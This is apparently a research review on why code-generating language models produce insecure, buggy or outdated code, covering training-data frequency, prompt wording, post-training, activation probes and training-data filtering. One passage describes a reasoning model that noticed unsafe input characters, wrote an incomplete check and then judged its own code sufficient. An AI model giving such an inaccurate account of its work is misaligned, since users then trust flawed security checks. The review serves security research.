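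The calculation also shows that a model can follow frequency without having seen a particular bug. If programmers often make a certain mistake after similar code, the model learns to make it there too. The results for pairs with neither version in the corpus are evidence against word-for-word copying as the main cause, but they are compatible with output following the conditional share. Al-Kaswan and colleagues similarly point out that these bugs should look natural to a model, because programmers wrote them and they got past testing and perhaps code review.

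Files with one bug may contain others, which could further increase the number of bugs a model writes. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, a single potential bug in the prompt cut the pass rate of one CodeGen model by more than half.

The exposure groups also don't account for how many times each version appears in the corpus, although some snippets appeared dozens or even hundreds of times. A pair in the group with both versions might have a hundred copies of the bug and one of the fix, or the reverse. The study therefore can't show whether a hundred copies have more influence than one, which is what the frequency argument is about.

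If a bug or its fix was in the corpus, the code around it usually was too. A model that has learned the surrounding code will probably match either the buggy or the fixed version more often. Consistent with this, the models matched neither version most often when they had seen neither. Comparing pairs in which the model had seen only the bug with pairs in which it had seen neither therefore exaggerates the effect of the bug itself. Pairs in which it had seen only the fix are a fairer comparison, since the surrounding code was probably familiar in both cases. Even these groups differ in other ways, such as how long the bugs had survived. Few studies in this field isolate one property of the training data while keeping the model and its settings the same, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers.

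The effect of exposure also depended on the kind of bug, and was particularly large for wrong numbers. When Mellum had seen only the fix, its geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 of 118 such pairs, or 74%. When it had seen only the bug, this fell to 56 of 158, or 35%. For wrong operators, such as `<=` in place of `<`, all the models favoured the fix regardless of exposure. A plausible reason is that a model can often work out the right operator from general programming rules learned from other code, whereas the right number, such as how many seconds to wait for a reply, may be specific to one project, so the model has to remember it.

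### Vulnerabilities and their patches

The same measurement problems affect a larger claim about security. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues collected 2,516 pairs of vulnerable and patched code for 2,422 publicly listed vulnerabilities. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, none further trained to follow instructions. They report that the models are biased toward insecure code in about 92% of cases.

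That figure counts a pair as biased if any one of three measures favours the vulnerable version. Total probability favoured the vulnerable version in about 84% of pairs, but perplexity and the model's average uncertainty about the next token each favoured the patch in about 75%.

Length probably explains much of the disagreement. Patches often add a check, and in this dataset the patched code was on average 71 to 136 tokens longer than the vulnerable code, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. Every extra token lowers the total probability. Even if a model gave each of 71 extra tokens a probability of 80%, the patched version would be more than seven million times less likely than the same text without them. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can instead favour the longer patch if the extra tokens are easy to predict. Neither result shows whether a model is more likely to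 write vulnerable or patched code.

Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result, because they found almost no correlation between the extra length of a patch and whether the model preferred it. But once a patch is long enough for the model to reject it, making it longer can't change the outcome, so we would expect a weak correlation even if length mattered a great deal. A better test would use only pairs of patches of equal length.

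The study's main example is a patch to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that moves a size check earlier without changing its wording. The published scores imply that the vulnerable and patched versions both have about 187 tokens, yet DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version about 135 times the probability of the patched one. One example can't show how common this is, but it does show that a model can prefer vulnerable code even when the two versions are about the same length.

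The study also compares the total probability of the vulnerable code with that of only one of many possible patches. A programmer can write the same size check in dozens of ways, and each may be less likely than the insecure form while all of them together are more likely, as with the three secure idioms in an earlier example. A higher total probability need not mean that the model will write the vulnerable version when it always picks the likeliest token, although the study claims it does. In the `trim` example, the bug had the higher total probability but the fix began with the likelier token.

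The team attributes the preference to insecure code in the training data, but it did not check whether that data contained the vulnerable version, the patch or both. For now, the 92% is poor evidence about the effect of exposure and not much better as an estimate of how often models write insecure code.

### Outdated library calls

Outdated library calls allow a more direct comparison between frequency and output, because researchers can count both the old form and its replacement. Developers of a library sometimes deprecate a function, which means that they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. PyTorch, a library for machine learning, has replaced one of its functions twice:

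```python
torch.gels(...)           # deprecated in 2019
torch.lstsq(...)          # deprecated in 2021
torch.linalg.lstsq(...)   # the current form
```

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries and searched public code for functions that use either form. They found 9,022 with an outdated call (32%) and 19,103 with a current one. They then cut each function off just before the call and had seven models continue it, always taking the most likely next token. Only 9 to 23% of the completions used either the outdated or the current call, often because the models called a different function. The table gives the share of outdated calls among completions that used one of the two.

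| Model | All prompts | Prompts from outdated functions | Prompts from current functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 25% | 78% | 9% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 33% | 90% | 11% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 34% | 90% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 34% | 79% | 17% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 34% | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 86% | 18% |

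The overall rates, from 25 to 37%, are close to 32%, but the design of the test makes this likely whatever the models learned. The prompts came from the same functions that the team had counted, so 32% of them originally continued with an outdated call. A model that reproduced every original function would score 32%, even if outdated calls made up 5% or 60% of its training data.

The models always output the most likely token, so without the influence of the surrounding code they would have used the current form every time. They can produce the outdated form at a rate near 32% only because some contexts make it more likely than the current one.

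The separate rates for outdated and current functions are therefore more informative. The models used the outdated call 70 to 90% of the time in code that originally used it, and 9 to 18% of the time in code that originally used the current one. The surrounding code also differs. When Wang and colleagues compared the names of variables and functions in the outdated and current code for each replacement, the overlap averaged only 27%. Old code tends to use other old functions, which a model can use as a clue. This is good evidence that output depends on the context as well as on how common each form is overall. Predicting how often a model writes outdated calls would require counting them separately in old-looking and new-looking code.

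Memorisation may also explain some of the 70 to 90%. The functions came from public projects, so the models may have seen many of them in training. Wang's team didn't check whether they had.

As a further check, this table compares the share of outdated functions the team found for each library with the approximate range of outdated calls across the seven models.

| Library | Outdated functions | Outdated calls by the models |
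|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |

For most libraries, the share of outdated calls in the models' output roughly follows the share in the code the team found, but the prompts had the same shares, so some agreement was likely. The exceptions are SciPy and scikit-learn. The models wrote SciPy's outdated calls far more often than the prompts would suggest, possibly because old SciPy code was more common in their training data than in the team's search. They wrote scikit-learn's outdated calls less often than the prompts would suggest. They may have learned to prefer the current calls, or they may have used neither form in most of the outdated functions, which would leave mainly current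 functions in the comparison. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for PyTorch's high rate. In 2021, its developers moved many linear algebra functions into a new part of the library, `torch.linalg`, without changing how programmers use them. The code around an old call therefore looks much like the code around a new one and gives the model little basis for choosing between them. If even a small majority of the calls in similar training code are old, a model that always picks the most likely token could use the outdated call nearly every time.

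## Causes of insecure output other than frequency

In the tests with library calls, models chose the outdated form far more often after old-looking code, even though their training had not changed. Models also wrote the buggy version of code more often than the fixed version when they had seen neither. Insecure code may therefore have causes other than the frequency of flaws in the training data, such as the request, the code in the prompt or training after pretraining.

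### Requests that do not mention security

People who ask for a program usually describe what it should do and don't mention security. If this omission causes the flaws, asking for secure code should remove many of them. The count and overall share of a flaw can't explain such an improvement, because the request doesn't change the training data. The conditional share might explain it, since the request is part of the context and training text that mentions security probably contains secure code more often than text that doesn't.

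Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 requests for security-sensitive code. On average, 55.8% of the programs had a vulnerability, and the rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. In a smaller test with 50 requests and five models, they added an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against overflow. The vulnerable share fell from 64.8% (162 of 250 programs) to 60.8% (152 of 250), a difference that could easily be chance.

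Blain and Noiseux blame the training data, and their main example is a line of C that all seven models wrote:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));   // reserve memory for n numbers
```

If `n` is large enough, the multiplication overflows. The result wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. They argue that C code on the internet mostly lacks a check for this, and that the models have learned to leave it out. The explanation is plausible, and memory flaws were about as common when the request mentioned overflow. But they did not count checked and unchecked calls in any training data.

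They also used their own company's detector, which may overcount because it checks for overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Most computers now calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where no positive 32-bit `n` is large enough to make this line overflow.

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording more systematically by writing three versions of each of 150 cryptography tasks. The insecure version encouraged a mistake, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code, and the secure version demanded good practice and ruled out known mistakes. Seven models wrote five programs for every request. At least one flaw appeared in 76.9% of the programs written from the insecure wording, 74.2% from the neutral wording and 71.7% from the secure wording.

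These differences are small for such different requests, probably partly because of how the team scored the programs. The team counted a program as vulnerable if it had a single flaw of any kind. The secure wording often removed the flaw it named, but the program still had others, so its score did not change. GPT-4o judged the programs, and a manual check found it was right about 86% of the time. GPT-5.1 Codex wrote vulnerable programs more often with the secure wording (73.7%) than with the insecure wording (65.3%). The team doesn't explain this, but longer and more careful programs may have given the judge more code to flag.

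Tests that attack the running program have found larger effects from asking for security, as with the agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), this request raised the secure share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs from 71.3% to 87.8%. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's share only from 59.8% to 63.0%.

When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticised and revised its own code, the share of its working programs that were secure reached 95.8%, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. In one case, it replaced the encryption method with a better one, whose output the test's decryption code couldn't read.

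### Flawed code in the prompt

Coding assistants usually read part of a project before they add to it. If they pick up flaws from what they read, they should write worse code after an insecure example than after a corrected version of it.

Another *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") survey, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), tested this with 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Six models wrote code after seeing one version or the other, with otherwise identical instructions. The insecure examples raised the rate of flawed output by 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant for any model (p > 0.31). Other instructions, including one to imitate the example's pattern exactly, gave similar results. The team concludes that models do not learn vulnerabilities from a single example.

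The published counts are less conclusive. Across the six models, a flaw appeared only after the vulnerable version in 287 cases and only after the patched version in about 187. The difference averages 17 functions per model, or 8% of the 200, which doesn't fit the reported range of 1.0 to 5.5%. The team also used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two conditions as unrelated groups, although both used the same functions. A paired test would compare 287 with 187 directly, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for some overlap between the models' results. The effect is probably small, but the experiment is weak evidence that there is none.

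*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that explore a whole repository. This may be because an agent can find several examples of how a project does something and follow them, whereas each of the 200 functions was a single example of at most 2,000 characters. The study also cites earlier work in which telling a model to ignore defective code in the prompt only partly helped.

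If the surrounding code affects how often a model writes insecure code, that would not be evidence against frequency in the training data as a cause. Projects that handle one query insecurely probably handle others the same way, so insecure code is more common near other insecure code in the training data. But such an effect would mean that the same model can have quite different flaw rates in different projects.

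### Recognising a flaw without avoiding it

A model may have learned to tell secure code from insecure code and still write the insecure form. If so, it should do well at reviewing code and answering security questions, but worse at writing secure programs.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it when writing code. However, all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

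*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models on both vulnerable and secure functions. A version of Claude labeled 63% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable, but also 57% of the secure ones. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models were right 40 to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the 78.7% may therefore come from a tendency to label any code vulnerable.

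Patir and colleagues have better evidence that models have learned the rules of secure programming. They turned 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, such as whether a rule applies in a given situation. The four models they tested averaged between 86% and 97%, depending on the set of rules. The share of the models' programs that both worked and were secure was lower than these scores, by 47.9 percentage points for single functions and 72.9 points for web applications.

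Those gaps overstate the problem, because choosing the right answer to a question is easier than getting every part of a program right. Many of the web applications also failed for reasons unrelated to security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced a working application in only 52.6% of attempts, and 65% of those applications were secure.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote a function that both worked and was secure in 60.5% of tasks, and in 91.6% when it had access to files and a command line. Its training data was the same in both cases, and it did not see the results of the security tests. The share of working functions rose only from 84.9% to 96.6%, so most of the gain came from tasks where the model would otherwise have written a working but insecure function.

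A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can identify unsafe input there and still write code that accepts it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. The model's reasoning noted that the characters `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid. The model then wrote a check for only slashes and empty prefixes, reviewed the code and judged it sufficient. An attacker could enter `evil.com#`, and the program would contact `evil.com`, because anything after the `#` is not part of the server's name.

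Han and colleagues tested six such models on two benchmarks. When a model's reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% of its working programs were still insecure, depending on the model and the benchmark. The team detected these mentions crudely, by searching only for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab".

The frequency argument is compatible with a model recognising flaws but still writing them. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish flawed code from secure code would fit its training data best by writing each as often as programmers did.

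### What a probe can show

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model without asking it anything. As a model reads a piece of code, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from them:

```
score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + b
```

Here the *a*s are the activations. The researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is positive for as many vulnerable examples as possible and negative for secure ones. They then check the formula on examples they did not use to choose the weights.

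Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of nine types of weakness, using models' activations at the last token of vulnerable and secure functions. The table compares the probes' results with the same models' answers when asked directly.

| Model | Correct when asked | Correct with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51% | 69% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 82% |

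The models' activations therefore contain information about vulnerability that is missing from their answers. But the probe is trained on the researchers' labels and may detect something other than security. Since patched code is often longer, for example, a probe could do fairly well by detecting length or an extra `if`. Each probe also had only about 50 to 150 training examples, few enough for accidental patterns to matter. And the probes were applied to finished functions, so the results don't show whether the information was available when the model had to choose the next token, or whether the model would have used it.

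Changing the activations is a stronger test. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for vulnerable code from those for secure code and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of programs in which CodeQL found no targeted flaw from 76.8% to 84.0%. The best of their other methods reached 85.7%. The model also solved slightly more programming problems. So the activations that distinguish secure from vulnerable code seem to influence what this model writes.

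The evidence is weaker for pushing the activations towards vulnerable code, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's share of secure code only from 76.8% to 75.5%. It is also weaker for larger models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, pushing the activations towards secure code raised that share by less than one percentage point. The team suggests that the changes for different weaknesses partly cancel out when it adds them together to make code less secure.

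*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a better-timed probe. It predicts from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any code, whether the program will be secure. Even this kind of probe may only detect tasks that models often get wrong. The study fits separate probes for each language and type of weakness, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because tasks within each group still differ.

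### Flaws that one model repeats

If the frequency of flaws in public code were the only cause of insecure output, models trained on much the same code should make much the same mistakes. Some evidence suggests they do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models had similar rates of vulnerability and broadly the same kinds of error.

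Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, found something similar with 12 models and 899 tasks. The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained only 6%. Even so, the share of working programs that were insecure ranged from 24% to 60% across the 11 open models. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the share was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

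Models with similar overall rates of flawed code could also differ in which flaws they tend to produce. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently each of six models repeats its own flaws. The models wrote 1,050 web applications of five kinds, including online shops and blogs. The team scanned these with static analysers and treated two flaws as the same if the same rule flagged the same feature, such as registering an account. The table shows the share of each model's distinct flaws that recurred under three conditions.

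| Model | Same feature in another program | Same task in other words | Another kind of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 23% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 21% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% | 53% |
| Composer | 44% | 36% | 57% |
| Grok | 31% | 12% | 57% |

The researchers conclude that many flaws recur consistently in a given model, however people phrase a request. Their rewording test supports this only weakly, because most of the flaws they found appeared in only one version of a task.

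They also point out that flaws recurred more often across different kinds of application than among applications of the same kind, where the rate was 28 to 46%. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A flaw counts as recurring across kinds if it appears at least once in any of the four other kinds, so it has many more programs in which to recur.

These scores also compare each model only with itself. All six could score highly even if they had learned the same habits from the same public code. Showing that the habits belong to particular models would require testing whether the flaws in a model's program match those in its other programs better than those in other models' programs for the same tasks. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret without the models' training data, since one model may have been trained on more insecure examples.

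### Post-training, language and difficulty

Post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) can change how a model writes code even if the post-training data contains no code. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a Llama and a Qwen model on ordinary online comments. The models solved as many short Python problems as before, but the rate of flaws in their programs rose by 16%. When the fine-tuning used toxic comments, the rate rose by 34%. The insecure code in the models' training data stayed the same, so its frequency can't explain these increases.

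The flaws may have had little to do with security, though. The programming tasks came from HumanEval, a set of small exercises that offer an attacker little to exploit. The team also counted errors and warnings from Pylint, which is not a security tool.

Post-training can also make code safer. Patir and colleagues found that security training raised the secure share of Qwen2.5-14B's working web applications from 30% to as much as 49%, without any change to its pretraining. Differences between a finished model's output and its pretraining data may therefore come mainly from post-training.

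Differences between programming languages can look like effects of frequency. The models that Datta and colleagues tested wrote secure code much less often in C than in Python. This could be because a larger share of the C code they learned from was insecure, or because an ordinary C function has more places for a security mistake. C leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and its integers can overflow, unlike Python's own. Models may also understand C's dangers less well, since they did worse on Patir and colleagues' questions about rules for C (87 to 91%) than on those about general rules for web programming (94 to 97%).

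Harder tasks also tend to produce more flaws for reasons unrelated to the training data. They often involve more places where a mistake can occur, as a whole file does compared with a single function. If each place had an independent 10% risk of a vulnerability, an application with ten such places would be vulnerable 65% of the time.

Some tests are also nearly impossible to pass. Rahman and colleagues note that some tasks have security tests for requirements the request never mentions. Among the tasks for CWE-770, a weakness that lets a user consume unlimited memory or other resources, 98% tested for a limit that the request did not state, so a model might add a sensible limit of its own and still fail.

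This makes it hard to interpret the finding that the choice of task matters much more than the choice of model. Some tasks may have a high conditional share of flawed examples in every model's training data, while others are difficult or have hidden requirements. Another result in *SPLASH* is hard to interpret for the same reason. In 86% of cases where a working program was insecure, all of the same model's other samples for that task at the same temperature were also insecure. Either a high conditional share or a hidden requirement that no sample could meet would produce this pattern.

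### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these causes from frequency, researchers would have to vary the training data and the other conditions independently. Some studies already vary the context a model sees, so they can measure its effect, but they don't vary what the model learned in training. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* compares versions of a repository that differ only in whether related code is secure, and adds a version without the related code where possible. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares a model that sees selected parts of a repository with the same model when it sees only the file it has to complete. Its requests never mention security, and it tests every working program for vulnerabilities by attacking it.

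A fuller experiment could train several copies of a small model from scratch. Each copy's training data would contain the same number of database lookups, but the share that is insecure would be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The researchers would test each copy before and after the same post-training, varying whether the request mentions security and whether the surrounding code is secure, insecure or absent. All the tasks would be in one language and state every requirement that the tests check.

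The results are easiest to compare as odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of no flaw. At temperature 1, if the causes act independently:

```
output odds = training odds × request × surrounding code × post-training
```

Each of the last three factors is 1 if its cause has no effect. Suppose asking for secure code halves the odds of the flaw. A model trained on data in which 30% of lookups are insecure would then write the flaw 18% of the time instead of 30%, and one trained on data in which 90% are insecure would write it 82% of the time instead of 90%. The same halving of the odds would lower the rate by 12 percentage points in the first model and 8 in the second.

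If all five copies wrote the flaw equally often, its frequency in the training data would not matter, at least over this range. If the rate at which they wrote it rose with the insecure share but stayed above or below it, comparing results across the other factors would show how much each had shifted the rate. The causes may also interact. For example, asking for security might help a model that had seen many secure lookups but not one that had seen hardly any.

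## Removing or rewriting flawed examples

A researcher who trains a small model from scratch can make exactly 30% of the database lookups in its training data insecure. Developers who start from public code cannot set this share, because nobody has sorted that code into secure and insecure examples. They can run a detector over it and either delete the code it flags or have another model rewrite that code. How well deletion works depends largely on how many flaws the detector misses.

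### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose that a share *p* of the examples of a task are flawed, and that a filter deletes a fraction *r* of the flawed ones and nothing else. The conditional share becomes:

```
new share = p × (1 - r) / (p × (1 - r) + 1 - p)
```

The table applies this formula to the invented corpus from earlier, in which 800 of the 1,000 functions that unpack an archive were flawed. The last column is calculated with the temperature formula.

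| Flawed functions caught | Conditional share left | Flawed output at a temperature of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 1% |

At temperature 1, catching half of the flaws helps a little. At 0.2, it changes almost nothing because the flawed form is still the most common one. If there is a single secure alternative, it becomes the likelier choice only when *r*, the fraction of flawed examples removed, exceeds (2*p* − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of examples with the flaw. A weak filter therefore helps least with the most common mistakes. The threshold is a third for a flaw in 60% of the examples and about 95% for a flaw in 95% of them, which may be roughly the situation with line breaks in log messages.

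If the filter also deletes a fraction *f* of the secure examples through false alarms, the odds of the flaw change by a factor of (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). A crude rule that flagged every call that unpacks an archive, checked or not, would delete flawed and secure functions in equal proportion. The share would stay at 80%, and the model would have fewer examples of the task to learn from.

Researchers seldom know *r*. In the earlier Copilot test, CodeQL flagged 18% of the samples and human readers flagged 74%. If the readers were right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, CodeQL caught about 24% of the flawed samples. A filter with that catch rate would lower a conditional share from 80% to 75%.

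### Cleaning four million functions

The best evidence on deletion comes from Improta and colleagues, who followed their audit of The Stack with a training experiment. Their training set had 4,413,130 Python functions, each with an English description. Semgrep, running 686 rules, flagged 219,723 of them (4.98%) and reported syntax errors in another 37,253. The team fine-tuned one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on the whole set and another on the 4,156,154 functions left after deleting both groups. The two copies and the original model then each wrote 551,641 functions from held-out descriptions and signatures.

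| | Original model | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| pass@1 on HumanEval | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Deleting about 6% of the training functions cut the flagged share of the output by more than half, with no visible loss of skill. The team describes the odds of a flagged function as six times higher for the model trained on the full set, but that ratio seems to cover only the prompts on which the two models differed. In the published figures, only the model trained on the full set wrote a flagged function for about 24,000 prompts, and only the model trained on the reduced set did so for about 3,800. Over all prompts, the odds were about 2.8 times as high for the model trained on the full set.

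One prompt asked for a hashed column of a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, an old hash function no longer safe for cryptography, while the model trained on cleaned data used SHA-256. The filter worked as it should. Semgrep's rule removed functions that use MD5 and left those that hash in other ways, so the model used the most common form that remained. It is less clear that this makes anyone safer, since a hash of a listing number probably protects nothing.

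The team deleted every function in which Semgrep reported a syntax error, but the rate of broken output barely changed. Broken functions made up only 0.84% of the uncleaned data. Most of the 7.13% of output that was broken must therefore have come from mistakes the model didn't copy from its training data, which deleting examples does little to prevent.

### Frequency fits three kinds of flaw out of four

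The descriptions came from the same corpus as the training functions, so a model that reproduces training frequencies at temperature 1 should write flagged functions about as often as they occur in its training data. The two rates, 4.98% and 5.85%, are close, but partly by chance.

Semgrep sorts its findings into security weaknesses, such as SQL injection; best-practice issues, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding; maintainability issues, meaning useless or confusing code; and correctness issues, meaning likely bugs. Best-practice issues made up about 53% of the findings in the training data and maintainability issues about 20%. In the output of the model trained on everything, the figures were 25% and 65%. The next table converts the published shares into issues per 1,000 functions. The training-data figures are estimates because the team gave those shares only in round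 numbers.

| Kind of issue | Training data | Output, trained on everything | Output, trained on cleaned data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 37 | 33 | 8 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 14 | 87 | 25 | 71% |
| Security | 14 | 9 | 5 | 45% |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | 2 | 32% |
| All kinds | 70 | 133 | 41 | 69% |

Three of the four kinds of issue appear somewhat less often in the output than in the training data, which is about what we would expect from the frequency argument. Maintainability issues appear six times as often in the output as in the training data. Improta and colleagues attribute most of the excess to method calls missing their parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing. Neither pattern is common in code written by people.

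Something other than their overall frequency in the training data must have made these patterns more common in the output. Small models tend to repeat themselves, and a function that repeats a pointless `if` ten times may produce ten findings. That would fit the higher number of issues per flagged function in the output (2.3, compared with 1.4 in the training data). Deleting the relatively few training examples still removed 71% of the maintainability issues, so the examples mattered even though their frequency is a poor guide to how often the model wrote the pattern.

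The relevant figure for security is the 45% fall, which is much smaller than 69%. On the same prompts, the original model's code had about 5,100 security issues. Fine-tuning on all the data barely changed that number, to about 5,000, while fine-tuning on the cleaned data reduced it to about 2,800. Perhaps the model had learned most of these habits in pretraining, and one pass over cleaned examples weakened them but did not replace them.

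### Reasons to discount the result

Semgrep both chose what to delete and judged the output. A model trained on code that Semgrep passes will learn to write code that Semgrep passes, and some of that code may be insecure in ways its rules don't cover, such as a query assembled in one function and run in another. Two of the researchers read 400 of Semgrep's findings and judged 97.75% of them correct. That check limits the false alarms, *f*, but gives no information about *r*, because nobody read the functions that Semgrep had passed. Running a second analyser or a set of attacks on the two models' output would be a fairly easy way to find out how much of the gain is real.

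The experiment also tests deletion only in fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder had already been pretrained on two trillion tokens, mostly code, which the team could not access and so could not clean. The flaws that remain in 2.16% of the output may come from that data, in which case filtering the pretraining data as well would work better. But the model was trained on the cleaned functions last, and recent data has more influence than early data, so a filter applied only to pretraining might do worse.

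HumanEval measures coding skill with only 164 problems, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.50 is two or three problems at most. A true loss of five percentage points could easily go undetected in a test this small. A large loss is unlikely, because both models reproduced the original function exactly in 11% of the 551,641 cases.

The team seems to have trained each model only once, so the effect of ordinary variation between training runs is another unknown. They also did not train a third copy after deleting the same number of functions at random, though random deletion seems unlikely to have halved the flaws.

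### Five prompts and a lot of broken code

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Catherine Xia and Manar Alalfi ran a much smaller version of this experiment. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older model, on 113,811 Python functions and another on the 106,846 of those that Bandit had not flagged. They then gave both copies five prompts about risky tasks, such as encrypting a string or running a shell command.

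Each prompt produced the same output all three times it was submitted, so the comparison covers only five functions per model. Most of these functions did nothing useful. When asked to run a shell command, the model trained on all the data wrote the same two lines 54 times and never ran the command. Neither model's function for the encryption task encrypted anything.

The only difference in security was in the database lookup. The model trained on all the data pasted the username into the query. The model trained on filtered data used placeholders, but it repeated the username condition so many times that the query could not run. The pair illustrates what a filter should do, but a single pair could easily be chance, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

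They also conclude that filtering did not make the code less correct. But nearly all the code from both models is broken, so filtering could have made it only a little less correct. The two functions they rated correct read data from a file, but the version by the model trained on the unfiltered data returns a different variable from the one it has just loaded.

### Filtering before pretraining

Many people recommend filtering code before pretraining. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, lists filtering among the defences against insecure output. *TOSSS* (2026), a security benchmark, calls filtering challenging at scale and suggests training on up-to-date versions of open-source software instead.

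At least one company has removed flawed code from its training data. In *aiXcoder-7B*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a code model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Before training, they deleted every code file that failed to parse. They then ran SonarQube, which looks for bugs, vulnerabilities and poor style, and deleted the files it flagged. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 54.9%, against 48.2% for a version of CodeLlama nearly five times as large.

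This provides almost no evidence about security, because all six benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues used measure whether the model completes code correctly, and they compared it with other organisations' models, which differ in many ways besides the filter. Deleting whole files can also discard good code, since a file with one insecure query may have twenty good functions. If long files are more likely to contain a finding, the filter will leave a higher proportion of short files in the data.

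As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of two models pretrained on the same code, one with a security filter and one without, and then tested with attacks on the programs they write. This is probably because pretraining two models is expensive.

### Removing duplicates

Nearly every developer of a code model already removes some code from its pretraining data, namely copies. The main motive is skill. In *The Stack* (2022), removing near-duplicates from the Python training data raised a model's pass@100 on HumanEval from 27% to 37%. (pass@100 is the fraction of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts works.)

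The usual method for removing near-duplicates breaks each file into overlapping sequences of, for example, five tokens. It compares two files by dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. If the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.7 or 0.85, the files count as near-duplicates. The method then groups near-duplicates and keeps one file from each group.

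Deduplication removes copies regardless of whether the code is secure. It lowers a flaw's conditional share if people copied flawed code more readily than secure code, and raises it if they copied secure code more readily.

A greater worry is that a flawed file and its corrected version usually count as near-duplicates. If a fix replaces one token in a 1,000-token file, it changes five sequences, so the two versions share 991 of 1,001 sequences and score 0.99. The program will group them and keep only one, using a rule that its developers probably chose for reasons other than keeping the corrected version.

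In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured which versions survive near-duplicate removal when a training set includes every past version of each file, as some newer ones do in part. Chopra ran the removal program released by BigCode, the project behind The Stack, on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen projects and ten large, mature ones. The program keeps the first member of each group of near-duplicates in its input, and Chopra supplied the versions in an order unrelated to their dates. The current version survived for only 52% of the files in the random sample and 40% in the mature projects. Sorting the versions newest first raised both figures to 94% and added very little to the size of the result.

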